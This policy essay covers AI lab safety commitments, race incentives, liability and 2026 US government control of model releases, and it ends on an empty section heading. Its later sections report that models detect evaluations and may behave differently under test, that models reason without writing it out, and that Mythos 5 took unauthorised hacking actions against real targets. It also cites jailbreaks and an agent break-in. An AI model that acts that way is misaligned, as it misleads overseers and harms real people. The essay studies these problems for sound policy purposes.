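Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds if it lacked adequate protections. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and, according to PC Gamer, now commits to implementing safeguards and publishing evaluations and updates. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, that "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would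 set the pace.

After giving up the promise, Anthropic still paused training that summer and delayed it again in the autumn, but customers and governments could no longer predict when it would stop. Supporters of flexible policies argue that companies should be free to replace a rule written years in advance, because it can divert effort from real dangers to obsolete ones. This is a fair argument against rigid rules, but a weaker one for letting the company alone decide which rules are obsolete, since its view may change when a rule becomes expensive to follow.

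OpenAI has a longer list of lapses. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of very capable AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and former employees told *Fortune* that the team had never received close to that amount. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks, which the company disputes (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The same month OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework because Astra was close to the top cyber threshold (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The rewrite may well make the rules stricter, but a threshold that a company can revise as a model approaches it offers outsiders little assurance.

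The most serious allegation, from a *New York Times* report that Basu cites, is that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, OpenAI had the inside knowledge that makes self-regulation attractive, and its executives did not act on it.

Google and xAI have missed commitments to publish safety information. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they and 14 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and gave itself three months to finish it, but took about six. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. Google regarded the early version as experimental, but 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise.

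These two cases show that companies can miss even commitments that are easy to keep and easy to check. A late document harms nobody by itself, and both cases are much less worrying than the warnings at OpenAI. Judging companies by their number of lapses would be unfair to those that promise most, because a developer with a vague policy, or none, has very little to break.

### The pressure to release

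The head of Anthropic warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom." This could happen even if nobody is reckless. Suppose two companies have similar, dangerous models, and each must decide whether to hold its model back. In each cell, the first number is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

| | B holds back | B releases |
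|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by holding back. So A does better by releasing no matter what B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore release and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

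Amodei thinks reputation can change the payoffs. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice, and customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. In the example, if holding back earned a company an extra 1.5 in goodwill, it would get 4.5 by holding back and 4 by releasing when its competitor held back, and 2.5 by holding back and 2 by releasing when its competitor released, so both companies would hold back.

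Investors seemed to reward Anthropic in November, when its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This is weak evidence, because it covers one day's trading and the company had been public for less than two weeks. Nolan also mentions weekend rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which might have attracted buyers too. Restraint also helps a company's reputation only when people can see it, and customers who notice that a company has withheld a model can't see whether it cut short its safety tests.

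Repeated dealings can help too. Suppose the two companies face the same choice with every new model, and each will hold back until the other releases, after which it will always release. Let *d* be the value a company places on the next round compared with the present one, where 0 means it does not care about the next round at all and 1 means it cares equally. Holding back for good is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Releasing now is worth 4, followed by 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good when

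3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is the same as *d* ≥ ½.

This cooperation is easiest to sustain when companies can see each other's behaviour and expect to compete for a long time. If a company can weaken its safeguards without being noticed for one extra round, the required value of *d* rises to about 0.71. A company will also place little value on later rounds if it believes that its next model could give it a permanent lead, and companies that use AI to build better AI have some reason to believe that. The example also leaves out other developers. If a third developer was going to publish similar weights anyway, joint restraint might be worth less than 2 to each company, which would leave them no reason to cooperate.

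A company could instead pause alone and invite others to follow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a limited version in which staff work on alignment and products during the pause, and training resumes if no one else stops. This would limit what the company loses by going first. Irving acknowledges, though, that when a promise depends on a competitor's behaviour, companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence of that behaviour, which they seldom do.

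A binding agreement is a way out of a prisoner's dilemma, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to keep products off the market. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

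The suit may fail, since several executives can favour the same policy without conspiring. It could still make lawyers nervous about the accord's planned meetings on safety standards. The subscribers also have a point, because an agreement to withhold a model could be a convenient way to avoid competing on price. A law could make both companies hold back without any agreement between them. In the example, a penalty of 2 for releasing a model without approval would make holding back the better choice whatever the other company did. It would cut the payoff for releasing from 4 to 2 if the other company held back, and from 2 to 0 if it did not.

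That is a good argument for public rules if the model really is dangerous. The payoffs in the table cover only the two companies, not their customers. If the models were safe and useful, the public would want both companies to release them, and the pressure that looks harmful in the table would be ordinary competition.

### Liability instead of approval

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, thinks companies already have sufficient reason to be careful. He points out that Anthropic found the danger in Mythos Preview through its own testing and dealt with it without a government mandate. He thinks lawsuits will reinforce companies' commercial incentives to be careful. As courts decide individual cases, he expects them to reveal which capabilities and design choices cause injuries, and he expects industry standards to develop from the results. Lyons accepts that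 this would be slower and messier than licensing, but he thinks it would adapt better.

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out when this kind of argument works. Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than a regulator could, and it is cheaper to run because courts become involved only after harm has occurred. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or would often escape being sued. AI developers know much more about their models than officials do, which favours liability, but dangerous cyber capabilities raise both of the problems that favour regulation.

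Suppose releasing a model carries a 2% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and better safeguards would cost $3 billion and reduce the chance to 0.5%. The safeguards prevent an average of $7.5 billion in harm, so they are worth buying. A company that could pay the full $500 billion would buy them to reduce its expected liability. But a company with $100 billion can lose no more than that, so the safeguards save it an average of only 1.5% of $100 billion, or $1.5 billion. It would do better financially to skip them and risk bankruptcy.

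Even the largest developers might be unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Basu cites a report that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, but a valuation is not cash, and much of it would disappear after a catastrophe that made customers and investors leave. Compulsory insurance would help smaller companies pay, and insurers would have a reason to inspect them, although no insurer is likely to cover hundreds of billions of dollars in losses from one event.

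Tracing the harm to a particular model is harder still. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital, the exploit may look like any other, and the hospital may never learn which model wrote it. Even if it does, the developer can argue that the criminal was responsible, or that a competitor's model would have worked just as well. If victims could prove their case only one time in ten, the safeguards in the example would save even the richest company an average of $750 million, a quarter of what they cost. To make up for the cases that fail, a court would have to award ten times the damage in the one that succeeds, or $5 trillion, which is more than any of these companies could pay.

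California's case against OpenAI avoids most of these difficulties. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents carried out the attack, so the state doesn't have to identify the model or company responsible, and OpenAI cannot blame a criminal customer. If California wins, developers will have a stronger reason to supervise their agents, and the evidence could show what executives knew beforehand. A win would do much less to settle who should pay when an unknown attacker uses a publicly available model.

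The case also shows how slowly liability works in this industry. By the time California sued, four months after the break-in, OpenAI had released Astra to the public and GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the break-in either, because the agents broke in during an internal evaluation.

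## How the US government came to control releases in 2026

Between April and September 2026, the Trump administration opposed wider access to one Anthropic model, forced two others off the market, asked OpenAI to launch another in stages and reviewed a fifth before its release. Congress had passed no law on releasing AI models, and in June President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of them. Critics call the result "de facto licensing", meaning that companies need the government's permission in practice, though not by law.

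### From an objection to a draft order

Within weeks of announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic wanted to offer it to about 70 organisations beyond the 50 or so that already had it. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the White House told the company that it opposed the plan, partly for security reasons. Officials also worried about capacity. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks and others in the administration thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. New users might therefore have slowed the service for existing ones, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. The government had this concern as a customer, and a drug regulator would have no grounds to refuse a product for such a reason.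 Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, so the objection at most delayed the expansion.

By early May, officials were discussing more general rules. Some wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, went much further in a television interview, saying that models which might create vulnerabilities should reach the public "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

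The draft order that followed was voluntary, unlike drug approval. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) compares it with the final version. Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The draft explicitly ruled out using it to create a licensing requirement. The White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May, then cancelled the ceremony at short notice after Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

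In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), the legal scholar Jessica Tillipman reports that opponents had a narrower objection behind the one about China, a fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a version that kept the disclaimer and cut the 90 days to 30.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days from 2 June to set up a process for "covered frontier models", the models whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold. The process works as follows:

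1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, in consultation with other departments.
2. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building a model.
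3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners receive early access.

The order's third step concerns government access in the 30 days before a developer gives a model to trusted partners, and it sets no wait before public release. Many accounts, including Axios' *AI+ Government*, describe the step as access before public release, which is easy to misread as a 30-day wait before a company may launch. Under the order, a developer that plans to give a model to selected security firms on 1 October could give the government access at any time from 1 September. It could then release the model to the public on 2 October, a year later, or never, because the order doesn't mention the interval between release to trusted partners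 and release to the public. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a single day of access would fit the text. Officials do not have to reach any decision by the end of the period, and the developer does not have to wait for one.

For a model like Mythos Preview, which went to partners long before the public could use anything similar, the order would simply have given the government access first. The order fits less well when a developer wants to launch straight to the public, since there may be no partner release to count back from.

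Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This limits what officials can do under section 3 but not under other laws, and section 5(a) expressly preserves the authority that agencies already have. The disclaimer therefore did not rule out licence requirements altogether, and the government imposed one within ten days.

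The order gives companies few ways to dispute a decision. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model is covered without learning why. Under section 5(c), nobody can enforce the order against the government in court.

However, the order can cover a model without blocking its release. Tillipman compares the designation to a risk label, and the order attaches no safety standard to it. Much of the order is about getting capable models to organisations that need them for defence, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Tech Policy Press made a related criticism of the May draft, that the NSA would learn what a model can do by studying it first but would not be reviewing its safety on the public's behalf.

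Most early readers thought the order would change little. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described it as largely an extension of the testing that leading developers had already agreed to with CAISI. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that it "gets the balance right". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was among the few who expected officials to use its open-ended wording to extend their control.

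### The export directive of 12 June

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter three days after the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

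Commerce used its power over exports. It normally publishes rules on which goods and technologies need an export licence, but it can also write privately to a company to say that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter Commerce sent, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce cited two provisions. One is a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

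The first provision was an odd choice, because the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not identify any military-intelligence use. The letter also covered foreign nationals working in the United States, such as a British engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's offices. For them, the department relied on the "deemed export" rule in the export regulations, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country.

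It is doubtful that using a chatbot counts as such a release. A Fable 5 user never receives the model's weights or source code. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations, and that since 2016 it has not counted potential access alone as a release. The department could reply that foreign companies can ask a model millions of questions and train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chat count as a release.

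Commerce's argument was stronger for the few employees who could handle the weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a model's individual answers might also count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. The letter did not rely on this theory, since it restricted the models as a whole and did not name any such item.

The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. Such cases are hard to win, in part because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from most of the usual rules for agency procedure and court review. A court can still hear a claim that officials exceeded their powers. Commerce withdrew the directive a week after the suit, so the case may never settle what the law allows.

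The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood from conversations with officials that the cause was the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that the information reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier releases, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in making this argument. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

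The administration's caution was easier to defend than its directive. Anthropic had said in April that capabilities of this class were dangerous in the wrong hands, and officials now had a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards. They could reasonably have wanted the model switched off while experts checked. But a ban based on nationality would have been a poor remedy even if Anthropic had been able to apply it, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The directive also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users had never depended on the safeguards that Amazon's researchers bypassed.

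### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic sent its co-founder Tom Brown to meet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that their efforts had brought "significant progress" and that some trusted partners could use Mythos 5 again. Reddie quotes the letter, which lifted the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained banned. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

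Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic published a set of commitments the same day. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff and computing power for testing, notify them of serious jailbreaks, and show them its reports on attackers before publication. It presented these commitments as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. Some may already have been planned, but Anthropic was not in a strong position to refuse them while it was negotiating the return of its best product.

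### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to its source, officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

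OpenAI agreed. In a memo to employees, Altman called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model" and said he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The limited version came out on 26 June. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. According to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Tillipman cites, officials had told CAISI in June to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while they carried out the order, so outsiders have less information than they might have had earlier in the year.

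On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light to release GPT-5.6. The model went on general release two days later, 13 days after its limited launch. The White House disputed the source's description. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official said the June order bars mandatory licensing, but section 3(c) of the order does not go that far.

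Both accounts may be accurate. OpenAI broke no law by launching, and no one has identified a law it would have broken by launching two weeks earlier. But it changed its plans because officials asked, and it waited until they were satisfied.

### The August framework

The June order required officials to design the voluntary process by 1 August. On 3 August the White House announced that officials had met the deadline but would not describe the result. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework companies are supposed to follow. Asked about this, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

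Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the final version with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended that meeting or heard about it. The table combines their accounts in Nolan and in Axios' August story *Scoop* (2026).

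| Subject | Reported terms | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks | What "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days before release | Whether this means release to partners, as in the order, or to the public |
| Version to submit | As close as possible to the one the company will launch | What happens if the company changes it afterwards |
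| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Who decides if they disagree |
| Security | High-security storage, detailed logs of who uses the model, limits on employees' access | Whether the limits apply to government employees or the developer's own |
| Early users | Trusted partners | Who they are, and whether foreign governments can qualify |

Nolan thinks the framework's limits on employees apply to the developer's staff. If so, the framework would restrict in-house use of a new model for up to a month, which few proposals for regulation have tried to do. But the June order calls for protection against insider risk when the government holds a company's model, so the limits might apply to officials instead. No published document settles the question.

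The framework leaves out open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. It does not reach Chinese developers either, since a voluntary process could hardly bind foreign companies. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. But nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release is most valuable for the open models that the framework leaves out.

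Participants have had trouble working with the framework. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document at the August meeting, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that companies were essentially relying on their memory of it. Companies were still unsure whom to contact, who would review a model and which models the framework covered. One source summarised the government's definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in.

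Companies that missed the meeting are worse off. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms might not volunteer for a review they know so little about. In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes their argument that secrecy strengthens the largest developers while everyone else has to work without knowing what the framework contains. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the text was still not public on 13 October.

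Keeping part of it secret is defensible, because secret test questions are harder to cheat on and a detailed description of the threat might help attackers. Tillipman accepts this for the benchmark's prompts, attack methods and scoring. But these reasons don't justify making a company memorise the name of the office it is supposed to call.

The best-documented review since August is of Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed the model before its release. He called the process productive and noted that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." He did not say what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The strictest known decision in the following weeks was OpenAI's own choice to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

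### "De facto licensing"

Commentators on both the right and the left described the result as de facto licensing. On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argued that the supposedly voluntary order had created a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime. Thierer used similar words in August. From the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do, because the directive against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer.

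Such a threat could work even if the developer thought officials probably wouldn't carry it out. Suppose that waiting for officials to be satisfied costs a developer $50 million, and that a forced withdrawal after launch would cost it $500 million in lost sales and customers. Waiting is cheaper if the developer thinks there is more than a 10% chance that officials would respond to a refusal by ordering a withdrawal. A developer that had just watched Anthropic lose two models overnight could easily have put the chance above that. Knowing that the order might be illegal would not help much, because a lawsuit takes far longer than the first few weeks of sales.

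Tillipman describes how federal purchasing could also put pressure on developers. The leading developers all sell to the federal government and want to sell more. An agency choosing between two AI products could score a company higher if its model had been through the review. No rule would require the review, but a company that skipped it would lose contracts, and the agency could later make the review a minimum requirement. Federal security checks on cloud computing developed in much this way. They began as guidance to agencies in 2011, soon became a practical condition of selling cloud services to the government, and were eventually written into law. Contractors can also pass such conditions on to their suppliers, so a developer might face them even without a government contract of its own.

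This is still a prediction. The developers also had other reasons to cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI had been letting the government test their models since 2024, before anyone had threatened them. A company that takes part early can also help write the rules. Altman's "of course" could reflect fear of the government, a wish to please a customer, or a belief that the review is useful.

The phrase fits some of these events better than others. For 18 days in June, Anthropic needed an actual licence to give foreigners access to two of its models, so "de facto" is, if anything, too weak. GPT-5.6 is the best example of what the critics mean, because OpenAI had no legal duty to wait but held back a finished product until officials were satisfied. There is less evidence from the period since August. Nobody outside the process knows whether any company has ignored the framework, or what would happen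 if one did.

### Approval without a statute

In June the government had something close to a veto, but without the rules that normally accompany one. According to the Foundation for American Innovation post, nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval for a model as capable as Mythos. A veto without rules can still stop a dangerous launch. Carpenter and Ezell expect a veto to make companies run better tests, but that is much less likely without rules, because a company has to know roughly what results the regulator wants. OpenAI could send experts to Washington to answer questions, but it could not have designed a test even months earlier to meet a standard that did not exist.

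OpenAI and Anthropic also had no official date for an answer. Both waited less than three weeks, compared with six to ten months for an FDA review. Informal control can be quick when senior officials give a case their full attention. It might be slower if ten companies wanted answers in the same month, or if the applicant were a start-up. Anthropic, valued at more than $900 billion, could get its co-founder a meeting with the commerce secretary.

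Drug law differs most from the government's control of AI releases when something goes wrong. If the FDA halts a clinical trial, its regulations require it to explain why in writing within 30 days. The health secretary can immediately suspend an approved drug that proves to be an imminent hazard, as happened with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977, but must offer the company an expedited hearing. A company can also challenge a final refusal of approval in a federal appeals court. An AI law could copy this emergency power almost directly. Under such a law, the government could still have switched off Fable 5 on 12 June, but Anthropic would have had a right to see the evidence and respond to it in front of someone other than the official who gave the order.

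A well-drafted statute could supply the missing criteria, deadlines and hearings, so none of this counts against requiring approval under one. But passing a law does not guarantee them. Commerce issued the June directive under an act of Congress that gave officials broad discretion and shielded most of their decisions from the courts. An AI licensing law written the same way could allow the events of June to happen again, with better legal authority.

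The episode is also poor evidence about whether officials can tell a dangerous release from a safe one. Anthropic's tests suggest that officials overreacted to the Amazon report, but the administration has not published the evidence it acted on. Fable 5's later record cannot show whether they were right, because the model returned with a new classifier and the government never had to defend its original judgement. If the government had been required to give its reasons, outsiders could at least have checked them.

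## Whether a regulator could judge a model's danger

The FDA can judge drugs partly because of conditions it did not create. Carpenter and Ezell note that the agency can identify the product and the company responsible for it, tests can measure the main risks, outsiders can see that a company is developing and testing something, and an unapproved drug is hard to sell. In 2024 they thought frontier AI met these conditions poorly, though they expected some of the obstacles to shrink with experience. The models of 2026 allow a more specific answer, at least for cyber-offence.

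### What counts as a new model

Every tablet of an approved drug contains the same molecule, so evidence from thousands of patients applies to the same product. The FDA also requires a company to get permission before making a major change in how it manufactures a drug, but lets it report minor changes in an annual report.

An AI model changes more often and in more ways. Suppose a regulator has approved a model for general release through an API, with safeguards against hacking requests, and someone then changes it in one of these four ways.

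| Change after approval | New weights? | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains it further and keeps the name | Yes | A later version of Mythos Preview completed a test network that had defeated the first |
| The developer trains a copy for security work | Yes | GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced requests, compared with 1.5% for the general model |
| A customer gives it new tools or runs many copies together | No | OpenAI's agents did things together that none could have done alone |
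| The developer removes a filter | No | Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards |

A rule that required new approval whenever a model's weights changed would cover extra training and a copy modified for security work, but not the addition of new tools or the removal of a filter. It would also cover an update that only improved the model's Spanish. A rule based on changes in the model's danger would be more precise, but the developer would have to test each new version to find out whether it needed approval.

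New tools are probably the hardest case, because customers add them to a model without telling anyone. A regulator can test the model with the best tools available at the time, but its approval will still be in force when better tools appear.

Accidents are also harder to learn from when it is unclear what counts as the product. If a drug damages someone's liver, doctors everywhere have reason to worry about that drug. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator needs to know how far a finding about one AI system applies to others. A jailbreak that works on one version of a model may fail on the next, or it may also work on competing models.

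### Who would apply

The FDA deals with a drug's "sponsor", the company that submits the application, whether or not it discovered the drug. Sponsors employ people whose whole job is to keep records and answer the agency's questions. The leading AI developers could act as sponsors without much trouble, because they are few and well known and already have staff who write risk reports.

Companies that build products on other developers' models are a harder case. Carpenter and Ezell note that they can make decisions that affect the risk but often lack the inside information needed to test it. A law could borrow the idea of a sponsor and make whoever offers the altered version responsible for it. That would work for a security company selling a product that runs on Mythos 5, but not for an anonymous person who downloads open weights, removes the refusals and posts the result.

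### What a test measures

A drug trial estimates how often something happens in a population. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, as long as future patients resemble the ones in the trial.

A cybersecurity test shows what a model did with certain tools, instructions and computing power. Suppose a model fails to break into a test network in 100 attempts. Its success rate under those conditions is probably below 3%. But an attacker can run the model 1,000 times and needs to succeed only once. If the true rate is 0.1%, the regulator has a 90% chance of seeing no successes in its 100 attempts, while the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

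The attacker may also be better at using the model than the evaluators are. Evaluators call it "under-elicitation" when a test fails to bring out everything a model can do. Mythos Preview, for example, was still improving when it reached the token limit that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had set. A regulator could demand more extensive testing, but it would have no obvious place to stop, whereas the designers of a drug trial can calculate beforehand how many patients they need.

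Tests can also miss dangers that nobody thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, with the stress tests that financial regulators use. Regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Safeguards need a separate test of how long they take to get past. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they examined.

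Safeguards that take an expert several hours to break are useful progress, but the next person may be able to copy the jailbreak in seconds. Drug regulators occasionally face the same problem. The painkiller OxyContin released its dose slowly until users learned to crush the tablets and get it all at once, and its maker eventually had to reformulate it. Most drugs don't attract people looking for ways to make them more harmful, but a cyber-capable model will attract many, so a regulator would have to keep testing its safeguards after approval.

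### Models that consider whether they are in a test

AI evaluators increasingly have to consider whether a model can tell that it is being tested, because that can affect the results. Drug trials have a similar problem, but only with the people involved, so researchers often keep patients and doctors from knowing who has received the real drug.

The British institute AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in one test before deployment, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes. The model did not necessarily conclude that it was being tested that often, let alone change its behaviour.

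Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to behaviour. Its researchers used tools to read a model's internal workings, and a judge scored how far any awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did. The score was high enough to connect that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published almost nothing about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

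A regulator could greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but in only 0.5% of the tasks it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of the regulator's tasks as tests, the regulator will measure a rate of 0.95% (0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5%), about a fifth of the true rate. The regulator could correct for this by counting only the tasks the model didn't classify as tests, if it could identify them.

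Evaluators try to judge whether a model is dangerous by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works, but models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier were limited to problems that would take about six minutes.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation. The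 model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

In a test of hacking skill, whether the model detects that it is being tested matters mainly when it fails. A working exploit demonstrates the skill either way, but a failure could mean that the model lacked the skill or that it did not use it.

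### The Hugging Face break-in

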